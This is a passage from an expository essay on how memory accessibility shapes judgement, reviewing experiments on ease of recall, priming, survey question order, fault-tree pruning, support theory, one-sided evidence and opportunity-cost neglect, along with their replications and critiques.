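In Schwarz's account, people interpret difficulty with whichever naive theory suits the question they are answering, and the theory behind the availability heuristic is one of several. Someone who believes that recent events are easier to remember can use difficulty to date an event. In an experiment by Xu and Schwarz, people who had to recall ten details of the Oklahoma City bombing placed it further in the past than people who had to recall two. Someone who believes that people remember what interests them can use difficulty to judge their own interests. In a survey experiment, respondents reported less interest in politics after struggling with questions about it, unless they could blame poor media coverage.

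In the study by Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli, people who struggled to recall childhood events blamed their memory, but the researchers could only infer which theory led them to do so. Winkielman and Schwarz (2001) instead gave participants a theory.

They asked people to recall either four or twelve childhood events, without specifying happy or sad ones. They then told some participants that unpleasant periods may be hard to remember because people avoid thinking about them. They told others that pleasant periods may be hard to remember because people do not dwell on them. Everyone who had recalled twelve events had the same sort of difficulty, but the two theories gave it opposite meanings:

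- If sad times fade from memory, difficulty suggests a sad childhood.
- If happy times fade from memory, difficulty suggests a happy one.

People who had recalled twelve events rated their childhoods in line with the theory they had been given about what difficulty of recall meant. Winkielman and colleagues report that, when the theory treated difficulty as a sign of a pleasant childhood, recalling twelve events led to better ratings than recalling four. This counts against the idea that difficulty affects judgement simply by being unpleasant, because an unpleasant feeling should have lowered the ratings under both theories.

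The experiment shows that people can use a theory they have just been given, but not that they use their own theories in ordinary life. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected, since the expected answer is easy to work out after hearing that sad childhoods are hard to remember. Because this was a few-versus-many experiment, it needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

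A more general weakness of the account is that a researcher with enough theories to choose from can explain almost any result after the fact. If difficulty lowers a rating, the researcher can say that people thought difficulty was a bad sign, and if it raises the rating, that they thought it was a good one. The account makes a testable prediction only when researchers supply the theory, measure it beforehand or let the question determine it. Schwarz acknowledged in 2004 that nobody had tested in one experiment whether people interpret the same difficulty differently when asked different questions.

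### Does remembering something make it seem important?

People commonly assume that they remember what matters. In *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, Murphy, Stefanidi and Brewer (2025) tested whether people also infer the reverse, that what they remember is important. In their first experiment, 103 undergraduates studied 20 scientific theories. They then saw each definition, tried to recall the theory's name, and rated from 0 to 100 how important the theory was for understanding the world. On average, they rated theories they could name at 67 and theories they could not name at 61. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how familiar each theory had been before the study.

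Students might have remembered some theories better because they thought them important. To test this, the researchers had about half of the 205 students in the second experiment also rate each theory while studying it. These early ratings did not predict which names the students would recall, which counts against that explanation. But the experiment also gave little support to the idea that recall changes people's opinions. Among students who rated the theories twice, the change in rating from study to test did not depend on whether they recalled the name, and recall no longer predicted the later rating once the researchers controlled for the earlier one. Murphy and colleagues call the results mixed. The experiment can't settle the matter, because students may have repeated their earlier ratings.

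In a third experiment, 99 students rated, after each attempt to recall a name, how likely they would be to pick it out from several options. When they could not recall the name, they tended to rate the theory's importance 0.17 points higher for each extra point on this 100-point scale. A student who felt sure of recognising one forgotten name (90) and doubtful about another (40) would tend to rate the first theory about eight points higher. Recall had failed in both cases, so the difference must come from something other than successful recall, such as a sense that the name was within reach.

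The fourth experiment changed the test so that some of the 202 students had to recall the names and others chose them from four options. Students who had to recall the names rated the theories they got right about six points higher than the ones they got wrong. Among students who chose from options, the gap was about one point and not significant, though their ratings were slightly higher, by 0.16 points per second, when they answered faster.

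These findings fit the naive theory that important things are easy to remember, but they are evidence about accessibility more than about felt ease. Students were not randomly assigned to remember particular theories, and recalling a name changes what a student knows as well as how the search feels. A student who succeeds rates a named theory rather than an anonymous description, and a name such as "Socioemotional Selectivity Theory" may itself make the theory seem important. That would also explain the fourth experiment, because students who chose from options always had names in front of them. Researchers could separate the ease of the search from the effect of knowing the name by giving hints for a random half of the theories, then telling every student the name before asking for a rating.

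## How does context bring some considerations to mind?

People who are asked how their life is going could think about their health, job, marriage and savings, but few consider everything. Schwarz and colleagues argue in *Accessibility Revisited* that people usually stop searching memory once they feel reasonably sure of an answer, so the answer depends heavily on what is most accessible when they start.

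Some information is accessible only for a while, because the person has used it recently or because a cue, such as the wording of a question, brings it to mind. Someone who argued with their spouse at breakfast will probably think of the marriage if asked at lunch how their life is going. Other information is accessible most of the time because the person uses it often. Psychologists call this *chronic accessibility*. A nurse who has spent years judging whether patients are in pain may notice signs of pain in strangers on a train.

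In a 1996 review, E. Tory Higgins argued that accessible information must also be *applicable*, meaning that it fits the case. Someone who has just read about burglars may take a noise downstairs for a burglar, but won't use the idea to explain a late train. Higgins and Brendl (1995), in *Accessibility and Applicability*, tested people who differed in how readily they thought of others as conceited. Some had also come across the idea shortly before. The participants read about a person whose behaviour fitted the word "conceited" closely or only loosely. Higgins and Brendl found that strong accessibility could partly make up for a poor fit.

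### Describing Donald

Exposing people to an idea to make it more accessible is called *priming*. *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation* (Higgins, Rholes and Jones, 1977) describes an early priming experiment in which 60 Princeton students were told they would take part in two unrelated studies. In the first, students heard ten words and kept each one in mind for eight to ten seconds while naming the background colours of slides. Four of the words were personality traits.

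The students then read about Donald, who had climbed Mount McKinley and driven in a demolition derby, and was thinking of crossing the Atlantic in a sailboat. In a pilot test, 43 per cent of people described this behaviour with a word like "adventurous" and 43 per cent with a word like "reckless". Donald also knew his abilities, relied on nobody and rarely changed his mind, and readers could see each of these traits as good or bad.

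Some students had kept in mind flattering words that fitted Donald, such as "adventurous" and "self-confident", and others had kept in mind unflattering words that fitted him, such as "reckless" and "conceited". Two further groups had words that were equally pleasant or unpleasant but did not apply to him, such as "neat" and "clumsy".

Ten students described Donald after hearing flattering words that fit him, seven of them mostly favourably and one mostly unfavourably. After unflattering words that fit him, the numbers were reversed. Words that did not apply to Donald had no such effect, so the pleasantness of the words cannot explain the result. More than half the traits the students named were synonyms of the words they had heard, such as "loner" for "aloof", so they were not just repeating those words.

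The students also rated how desirable Donald was, from −5 to +5. Among those primed with fitting words, the average rating straight after reading was 0.8 if the words were flattering and 0.3 if they were unflattering, which was not a significant difference. Ten to 14 days later, the averages were 1.0 and −0.8. Higgins and colleagues suggested that students at first allowed for the bias in their own descriptions and later stopped doing so.

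That explanation is plausible, but the delayed difference was only just large enough to be significant (*d* of about 0.65, with 20 people per group). Priming also made no difference to how students rewrote the passage from memory, although the researchers had predicted it would.

### The hostility experiment and its replications

Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer published a more influential version in 1979. Students received sets of four words and underlined three that made a sentence. In some booklets, 80 per cent of the sets produced hostile sentences, such as "break his leg", and in others only 20 per cent did. Students then read about the ambiguous behaviour of a man, again called Donald, who would not let a salesman in and refused to pay his rent until the landlord repainted the flat. The more hostile sentences students had formed, the more hostile they rated him, but this effect shrank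 as the gap between the two tasks lengthened.

The next year, Srull and Wyer's *Category accessibility and social perception* reported three more experiments with 256 students. Priming students after they had read the description made no difference, which suggests that the accessible idea affected how they understood the behaviour as they read it.

McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the first 1979 experiment in 26 samples. Participants who had formed mostly hostile sentences rated Donald 0.08 points more hostile than those who had formed few hostile ones (interval 0.004 to 0.16), but they rated the ambiguous behaviours 0.08 points less hostile. The original effect was about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

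In *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) tested hostile priming again in 29 laboratories to address some limitations of the earlier project. They found no significant effect in either a close replication with 2,123 people or a second version that used different methods with 2,579 people.

A 2004 meta-analysis of trait priming by Jamie DeCoster and Heather Claypool had found an average *d* of 0.35. The few-versus-many literature shows that such an average can differ greatly from what large experiments find. The replications do not refute the 1977 experiment, because they concern one trait and similar ways of priming it, while that experiment used other traits and a memory task. But its clearest result comes from 20 students, and there is now little reason to expect a few trait words to change anyone's opinion of a stranger.

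We can be more confident that using one idea makes related ideas more accessible. Higgins and colleagues describe a 1972 experiment in which people named the ink colour of a word while trying to ignore the word itself. They were slower to name the colour of "tree" if they had just encountered "elm", "oak" and "maple", because "tree" had become harder to ignore. The hostility replications cast doubt on whether an accessible idea then changes people's judgements. Schwarz and colleagues had also wondered whether a primed trait must come to mind *easily* to affect an impression, but little of that effect remains to be explained.

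### Asking about dating before happiness

A survey question draws people's attention to a part of their own lives, so it might influence later answers more than a stray word does. Surveys in the United States seemed to show such an influence, but in opposite directions. In one, married people reported more happiness with life in general right after a question about their marriage than right after one about their finances. In another, run in 1979, 52 per cent of married people called themselves very happy when the general question came first, but only 38 per cent did when it followed a question about their marriage. Most of these people had very happy marriages, so thinking about their marriages should have raised the figure.

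Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987) used the rules of conversation to explain the conflict in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, a working paper that led to an article the next year. If a friend asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?", the second question seems to be about your children, because the friend has already heard about your wife. If the friend first asks "How is your work?", the family question includes her. Because people try to give new information, survey respondents may leave what they have just reported out of their next answer when the two questions seem to belong together.

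To test this, Strack and colleagues gave 180 students at the University of Illinois a questionnaire that asked how happy they were with life and with their dating. One group answered the life question first. Another answered the dating question first, at the bottom of a page, and the life question at the top of the next. A third had the dating question first too, but an introduction announced that both questions concerned areas of life important to well-being. In a second experiment, another 180 students reported how many dates they went on each month instead of how happy they were with dating. These are the correlations between each dating question and happiness with life:

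| Dating question | Life first | Dating first | Dating first, shared introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness with dating | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Number of dates a month | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The second experiment rules out the possibility that students just ticked the same number twice. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66, so the number of dates accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation in reported happiness, compared with 1 per cent when the life question came first. Average happiness did not change significantly, presumably because thinking about dating cheered some students and depressed others. An analyst who saw only the dating-first answers would have concluded that dating matters a great deal to students' happiness.

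In a third experiment, with 40 students in Mannheim, giving two questions a shared introduction lowered the correlation between happiness with life and satisfaction with life from 0.91 to 0.59. The questions mean nearly the same thing, so the students apparently looked for a difference to report.

The researchers chose dating because an earlier study had found it closely related to students' overall happiness, yet the correlations in the life-first groups were close to zero. Part of the jump in correlation may come from how unusually low it was in those groups.

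In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai reported a similar experiment about people's relationships. In a comparison involving 100 people, satisfaction with the relationship and with life as a whole correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the relationship question came first. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment and records it as failed.

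That attempt, in 2018, had 7,460 participants. The correlation was 0.44 when the life question came first and 0.38 when the relationship question came first, a small but significant difference in the opposite of the predicted direction. Most participants had already done other tasks, which might have obscured the effect of a single question. But among the 470 who answered these questions before anything else, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders.

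The original account could still be right if some participants saw the two questions as belonging together and left their relationship out of the second answer, while others included it, so that the two tendencies cancelled out. The 2018 replication can't rule this out, because it compared only the two question orders and did not vary the introduction. But this explanation also makes the theory very hard to test with question order alone, because a higher correlation, a lower one and no change would all be consistent with it. Varying the shared introduction is more informative, and its effect still needs to be tested on the scale of the 2018 replication.

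### Part of the thing judged, or something to compare it with

Conversation is only one reason why people may not count an accessible fact. In 1992, Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed a more general account, the *inclusion/exclusion model*. To evaluate something, a person uses whatever information is accessible to form an idea of the thing and of a standard to compare it with. A fact that becomes part of the idea of the thing pulls the judgement towards itself (*assimilation*), while a fact that becomes part of the standard pushes the judgement away (*contrast*). Bless and Schwarz (2010) note that theories centred on the standard mostly leave out how context can also change a person's idea of the thing.

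The clearest examples involve a category and its members. Thinking of Richard Nixon, who resigned the US presidency over the Watergate scandal, lowers people's trust in American politicians in general, because he is one of them. But it raises their trust in Newt Gingrich, another Republican politician, because they compare him with Nixon. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the same asymmetry explains why Americans distrust Congress but trust their own representative.

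This example does not isolate the cause, because a general question and a question about Gingrich differ in other ways. A better test keeps the fact and the judgement the same and changes only how people classify the fact. In a study published in 1999, Bless and Schwarz did this using Richard von Weizsäcker, a very popular president of West Germany. He belonged to a political party, but his office required him to stay out of party politics. They asked some participants which party he belonged to, and others which office kept him out of party politics. Compared with people asked nothing about him, those asked about his party rated the party more favourably, and those asked about his office rated it less favourably.

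As an example with invented numbers, suppose a voter's opinion of the party is the average rating of the party members who come to mind, and the standard is the average rating of the other politicians who come to mind. The voter thinks of four people in each group and rates each of them 5 out of 10, so the party is level with the standard. The voter rates Weizsäcker 9.

If he counts as a party member:

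party = (4 × 5 + 9) / 5 = 5.8, which is 0.8 above the standard of 5

If he counts as an outsider:

standard = (4 × 5 + 9) / 5 = 5.8, so the party, still at 5, is 0.8 below it

The same man raised or lowered the party's standing by 0.8 points, depending on where the voter put him. If nine other people had come to mind in each group instead of four, the average would be (9 × 5 + 9) / 10 = 5.4, and the shift would be only 0.4 points either way. Schwarz and colleagues call this the *set-size principle*, and report experiments in which both assimilation and contrast weakened as more other information came to mind.

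A voter could also leave Weizsäcker out of both groups. This changes nothing if the voter would not otherwise have thought of him. If the voter would normally have counted him as a member, the party's rating drops from 5.8 to 5, even though he is not used as a standard of comparison. The students who read a shared introduction may have left out their dating lives in the same way.

According to Schwarz and colleagues, people tacitly check an accessible fact before they use it in a judgement. They leave it out if they think that it came to mind only because of some irrelevant influence, that it is not a feature of the thing they are judging, or that it would be inappropriate to mention again. This would explain why people who notice that a task has primed them often judge in the opposite direction to the prime.

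The model implies that using an atypical member to weaken a group's stereotype can lead people to see that member more stereotypically. In an experiment by Bless, Schwarz and others, participants read about a person who only partly fitted a group's stereotype. When later questions led them to treat the person as a member of the group, they saw the group less stereotypically but the person more so. When the questions led them to set the person apart from the group, the reverse happened.

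The model allows an accessible fact to shift a judgement in either direction, so researchers can fit it to most results after seeing them. It makes a firm prediction only when they set in advance how people will classify the fact, as Bless and Schwarz did with Weizsäcker.

### Information that comes to mind anyway

In a 1985 study, people who had written down three pleasant events in their present lives rated themselves happier with life as a whole than people who had written down three unpleasant ones. Schwarz and Strack (1999) concluded from such experiments, in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, that people form these ratings on the spot from whatever is accessible, rather than reporting a stable inner state. They argued that even finding a dime or the result of a football match may therefore have a profound effect.

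Schimmack and Oishi (2005), in *The Influence of Chronically and Temporarily Accessible Information on Life Satisfaction Judgements*, combined the studies of question order and added new experiments. They found that question order usually had little effect, and that people relied mainly on information that is always accessible to them. On Replication Index, Schimmack adds that the small effects are inconsistent from study to study. He also objects that showing what *may* influence an answer, as when experimenters arrange for people to find a dime, does not reveal how people answer an ordinary survey.

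The set-size principle helps explain why question order matters so little. People whose marriage is important to them will think of it whether or not a survey has just mentioned it, so the question adds nothing to what they would have considered. In the 2018 replication, satisfaction with a relationship and with life already had a correlation of 0.44 when people had not yet been asked about the relationship, which fits this explanation. A question should have more influence when it raises something people rarely consider, such as, perhaps, how many dates they go on each month.

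People who form a judgement on the spot can also give much the same answer each time. If a person's health, family and work come to mind on every occasion, and none of them has changed much, the judgement will hardly change either. The handbook chapter *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* argues that priming may affect reports of well-being but cannot account for how stable they are over time, so people must also draw on more lasting sources.

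*The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* reports a direct test of context effects in an ordinary survey, using answers the same people gave up to four years apart and at different points in a single interview. The topics raised during the interview had only small effects on how satisfied people said they were at the end of it.

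## Why are considerations that do not come to mind neglected?

Students who rated their lives before anyone mentioned dating gave ratings almost unrelated to their love lives, and nothing alerted them to the omission. Because people can miss such omissions, psychologists study neglect by comparing groups. They withhold relevant information from one group, then check how much that group's answers adjust for what is missing.

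### A car that will not start

An engineer's *fault tree* sets out the ways in which a system can fail. The failure is at the top, the main kinds of cause branch from it, and each branch divides into more specific causes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published in 1978 with a tree for a car that won't start. Students estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by starting trouble came from each branch. One group saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw pruned trees, each with three of the named branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. These are the average estimates, in delays per 100:

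| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | Missing |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Missing | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | Missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Missing | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | Missing |
| Mischief | 5.1 | Missing | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

On the first pruned tree, "all other problems" also had to cover the starting system, the ignition and mischief. By the first group's figures, it should have received 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8 delays, but it received 14.0. On the second pruned tree, it should have received 61.1 but received 22.7.

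Students who took no account of the missing branches would answer as if starting, ignition and mischief problems did not exist. If the remaining causes kept their proportions, "all other problems" would then account for 7.8 of the remaining 61.1 delays, or 12.8 per cent. The students' figure of 14.0 per cent is barely above that. For the second tree, the same calculation gives 16.7 per cent, so those students did allow a little for what was missing.

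The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen mechanics who saw the full tree put 6.0 delays under "all other problems". Sixteen who saw the first pruned tree put 21.5 there, when they should have put 44.1. They would have put 9.7 if they had made no allowance for the missing branches, so they made about a third of the adjustment needed, while students with the same tree made less than a twentieth. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh given that difference. These groups are small, but Chezy Ofir found the same pattern in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, where people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree but still adjusted too little.

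These experiments use the full-tree group's answers as the standard of correctness, but nobody checked those answers against real cars. The students in that group may have given too much weight to mischief because the tree mentioned it. The results show that two groups with the same knowledge gave incompatible answers, but not which answer was closer to the truth.

### Are the missing causes really out of mind?

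The obvious explanation is availability. People think of the causes they are shown, and the missing ones don't occur to them. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation against two alternatives in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

One alternative explanation was that the categories were ambiguous. A student might think of a loose ignition wire, find no ignition branch, and count it as a battery problem because both are electrical. The student has then thought of the cause but put it in the wrong category, so it wasn't neglected. The other explanation was the tree's credibility, since a reader might reasonably assume that whoever drew it had named the main causes and left out little.

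Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and observed people generating causes and, separately, sorting causes into categories. Biased availability was a broad problem, and ambiguous causes or categories made it worse. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although people had firm ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another mechanism. People asked to divide 100 per cent among several categories may start from equal shares and adjust too little, so their answers depend on the number of categories. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of the original 1978 article, report that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. This is consistent with Fox and Clemen's mechanism, since two branches would start with two shares instead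 of one.

Equal shares can't explain all of the pruning effect, however. With seven branches, an equal share is 14.3 per cent, yet students gave mischief only 5.1. If an average estimate is a blend of the equal share and the person's own belief, the equal share can make up at most 5.1/14.3, or 36 per cent, of the blend. Even that weight would have left "all other problems" with about 35 per cent on the first pruned tree, but it got 14. Russo and Kolzow's experiment suggests that the rest of the effect came mostly from a failure to think of the missing causes.

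People who draw real fault trees face the same difficulty, and nobody has a complete tree to check theirs against. Slovic and colleagues list cases in which experts overlooked a path to disaster. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. These cases were chosen after the accidents, so they cannot show how often experts miss things, but they do show that an omitted branch can lead to disaster.

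### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned this kind of finding into a general account of how people judge probability. Its starting point is that people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each described hypothesis A has some support, *s*(A), which is the strength of the evidence that the person can muster for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability that it is A is:

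P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

It follows that P(A, B) and P(B, A) always add up to 1. The departure from ordinary probability comes from what happens when someone splits A into parts, A₁ and A₂, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*:

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁ or A₂) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂)

The first inequality means that naming the parts can add support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. The second means that total support can rise further if people judge each part separately. The 1994 version treated the last two quantities as equal, but Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this assumption in 1997 after further experiments.

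Tversky and Koehler asked people about causes of death in the United States. One group put the probability that a death was from natural causes at 58 per cent. Others estimated 18 per cent for cancer, 22 per cent for heart attacks and 33 per cent for other natural causes. These three categories cover all natural causes, but the estimates add up to 73 per cent. Estimates are *subadditive* when people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts.

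Some invented numbers show how the theory produces these figures. Suppose that the support for cancer is 20, for heart attacks 25, for other natural causes 35 and for unnatural causes 40. The three natural causes have a total of 80, but the bare phrase "natural causes" brings less to mind, and has a support of only 55:

natural causes: 55 / (55 + 40) ≈ 0.58

A person judging cancer must weigh it against everything else. The other causes have a total support of 100, but "everything except cancer" is also a bare phrase, and might get 91. The same applies to the other parts:

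cancer: 20 / (20 + 91) ≈ 0.18

heart attacks: 25 / (25 + 89) ≈ 0.22

other natural causes: 35 / (35 + 71) ≈ 0.33

If every cause had its full support, natural causes would get 80/120, or 67 per cent. Lumping natural causes together lowers the estimate to 58 per cent, and lumping together the alternatives to each natural cause raises the sum of the separate estimates to 73 per cent. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so here listing the causes separately led people closer to the truth.

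Doctors also give less weight to diagnoses that are not named. In 1995 Donald Redelmeier, Koehler and others gave physicians the history of a woman with abdominal pain. Some physicians saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 per cent. Others saw the same list with three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent. A physician who is considering only two diagnoses may stop testing too early.

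Tversky and Koehler also found that the excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies, such as how many of 100 deaths had a given cause, than when they gave the probability for one case. It was larger when the evidence was compatible with several hypotheses. A detective who learns that each of four suspects had a motive might raise the estimate for all four, though one suspect's probability can rise only if another's falls.

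### Doubts about unpacking

Support theory assumes that people judge an event more likely when its description lists specific cases, which is called unpacking. Tversky and Rottenstreich found, for example, that people judged death from murder more likely when the question mentioned killings by strangers and by acquaintances. Others have tried to derive this effect. Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues, in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009), derive it from the mathematics of quantum theory, in which considering one question can change the answer to the next.

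A simpler rival needs neither reminders nor vividness. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argue in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) that people estimate probability correctly from remembered cases, except for random errors in reading those cases. Suppose that there is a chance *d* of misreading any one case, so that a death from cancer counts as something else or the reverse. If the true share is *p*, the average estimate is:

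estimate = *p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *d* = (1 − 2*d*) × *p* + *d*

Every estimate therefore includes an extra *d*, the error rate. Three parts together include 3*d* and the whole includes one, so the parts add up to 2*d* more than the whole. An error rate of 7.5 per cent would produce the gap between 73 and 58. Estimates for two opposite hypotheses still add up to 1 because the errors cancel, and support theory predicts this too. So subadditive estimates alone are poor evidence that people forget the parts of a whole when those parts are not listed.

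Noise explains the fault-tree results much less well. Like the pull towards equal shares, it inflates small categories, and the estimate for mischief is so low that it allows for only a little noise. Noise of this kind also would not explain why a single estimate changes when the question lists examples.

Steven Sloman and colleagues examined that last effect in 2004 and found that it can be the opposite of what support theory predicts. They compared judgements about death from "disease" with judgements about a longer description of the same category. When the description named typical diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and stroke, followed by "any other disease", estimates hardly changed. When it named less typical ones, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, estimates usually fell. This fall contradicts the first inequality, *s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁ or A₂), which implies that naming parts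 should never reduce support.

One explanation is that people already take "disease" to mean the typical diseases, so naming those adds nothing, while naming weak examples draws attention away from the strong ones. This resembles interference in recall. It also limits what we can conclude from the car experiment. A list helps when it contains something important that people would have missed, but an unrepresentative list can leave them worse off than no list.

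According to Idson, Krantz and colleagues in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, support theory requires the probabilities of two opposite hypotheses to add up to 1, but experiments have found sums both above and below that. Low sums occur on subjects about which people know little. For example, a person asked how likely it is that gasoline freezes at a higher temperature than alcohol may give a low probability because they can think of no reason to say yes. Someone else may give a low probability to the opposite hypothesis for the same reason. Each notices the lack of support for the hypothesis in the question but overlooks the equal lack of support for the alternative. Idson and colleagues proposed an extension of support theory to allow for this.

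### Hearing only one side

People in the car experiment might not have realised how much was missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, made the omission obvious. They gave people descriptions of legal disputes, such as that of a union representative who sued a drugstore for false arrest. Some participants knew they were reading the arguments for only one side. Others, whom the researchers called jurors, read both. Those who had read one side then predicted how many of the jurors had favoured the plaintiff.

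This measure is clever because the answer is a number that the researchers could count. Participants had to work out what people with more information would think, not give their own opinion of the case, and the obvious way to do that was to imagine the other lawyer's speech.

Participants' predictions were still biased towards the side they had read. They were also more confident than people who had seen both sides, and generally less accurate. Brenner and colleagues concluded that people do not compensate enough for missing information even when the gap is "painfully obvious".

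Most participants could presumably have come up with a passable argument for the drugstore, so their neglect of such arguments looks more like a failure to start searching than a failure of memory.

A larger study found that partial evidence also seemed adequate to people who, unlike Brenner's participants, didn't know that anything was missing. Hunter Gehlbach, Carly Robinson and Angus Fletcher (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,261 people, who read about a school with a failing water supply and had to decide whether it should merge with another. Some read arguments for both options, and others read roughly half of the material, chosen to favour one option. Which half people read strongly affected their decision. Yet people with half the material thought they had about as much of the information they needed as people with all of it did, and they expected most others to agree with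 them.

### Other uses for the money

Every purchase uses up money that could have bought something else. Economists call the best of those other uses the *opportunity cost*, and standard theory assumes that buyers take it into account. Shane Frederick, Nathan Novemsky and colleagues tested this in 2009 by asking students to imagine that they had some spare money and came across an appealing video for $14.99. The students could buy it or not buy it. For half of them, the second option was described as not buying the video and keeping the $14.99 for other purchases.

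People learn nothing from the added words, since they obviously keep any money they don't spend. Yet 75 per cent chose the video when the words were left out, compared with 55 per cent when they were included.

Later experiments have also found the effect, but it was smaller. In 2018, Arnoud Plantinga and colleagues reported five experiments with 2,325 people, using products that cost from $8.50 to $250. Reminding people of other uses for their money reduced their willingness to buy by about the same amount whether they were richer or poorer. The researchers had expected the reminder to have little effect on people with low incomes, who would already be used to thinking about what else their money must cover.

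In 2023 a preregistered meta-analysis by Amanda Maguire, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög pooled 39 experiments with about 14,000 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.22. The original difference between 75 and 55 per cent corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5. At the pooled size, a reminder would cut purchases from 75 per cent to about 67. The effect has held up better than that of the few-versus-many task.

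Neglect may not explain the whole effect. The wording "Keep the money for other purchases" also makes not buying sound more sensible, and some participants may take it as a hint not to buy. Since both explanations predict fewer purchases, an experiment needs another measure to distinguish them, such as whether people mention alternative uses of the money when they explain their choice. Neglecting other uses isn't always a mistake, because listing every possible use of $14.99 before each purchase would take too long.

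### The best story from what is in mind

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman summarized such results as "what you see is all there is". Fast, automatic thinking builds the most coherent story it can from the information active at the moment, and doesn't keep track of information it lacks. People's confidence then depends on how coherent the story is, and a story based on less information is often more coherent. In his example, most readers who are told that a woman is intelligent and strong begin to think she would make a good leader without asking what else they would need to know, even though the next two words might be "corrupt" and "cruel".

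Unlike common sense, this account predicts that more evidence will sometimes make people less confident, because the added evidence brings conflict into the story. Participants in the legal experiment behaved this way.

Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people living on flood plains treated the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. He put this down to an inability to imagine floods that had never happened. Purchases of earthquake insurance also jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. Both patterns could have other explanations, such as the cost of moving house or the price of insurance just after a disaster.

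The evidence suggests that people give unmentioned considerations some weight, though usually far too little, so the slogan is too strong if taken literally. Mechanics who saw a pruned tree allowed for some of the missing branches, and students who saw the second tree allowed for a few. The students who saw the first pruned tree came about as close to complete neglect as any group described here.

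This explanation can also be applied too easily, because after any bad decision one can find something the person failed to think of. It is informative only when a comparison group shows what people would have said when shown the missing item, as the groups given the full tree and the two-sided case did.

### Which remedies work?

Telling people to be careful does very little to reduce bias. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984 with students who held strong views for or against the death penalty. The students read two studies of whether executions deter murder, one finding that they do and one finding that they don't. People in this position tend to find fault with the study that contradicts their view and come away more convinced. Telling some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, made no real difference. Others had to ask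 themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if the same method had produced the opposite result, and this largely removed their bias.

That instruction, usually known as *considering the opposite*, works by giving people something specific to think about. In a 1980 study by Asher Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered two-option general-knowledge questions and stated how confident they were. Writing down a reason for their answer did not reduce their overconfidence, but writing down a reason against it made them better at judging how likely they were to be right. Presumably they had already thought of the supporting reasons, so only the contrary one was new. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman showed in 1995 that considering any plausible alternative also works, even if it is not the exact opposite.

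The remedy for one-sided evidence is similar. Brenner and colleagues found that predictions became less biased when participants first had to assess the relative strength of the two sides' arguments. Here too, people already had what they needed, and being asked to compare the two sides led them to use it.

Schwarz, Lawrence Sanna and Shari Stocker argued in 2002 that asking people to list too many alternatives would backfire, because the difficulty of finding ten other ways an event could have turned out would make the actual outcome seem inevitable. Their evidence has all the weaknesses of other few-versus-many studies, and it gives no good reason to stop at two alternatives.

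A better-supported drawback of listing is that it can make the listed possibilities seem too likely. In 2005 Philip Tetlock described exercises in which political experts spelled out many possible futures for countries such as Canada. The more scenarios they unpacked, the more probability they assigned, and the totals went well above 100 per cent. Experts who were more open to other points of view were affected most. Anyone who uses a list to widen their view should therefore check afterwards that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar problem in public debate. In the 1970s, researchers who worked with recombinant DNA drew attention to a remote risk that their new organisms might escape. The discussion soon made hypothetical dangers seem real, and several of the scientists came to regret having raised them.

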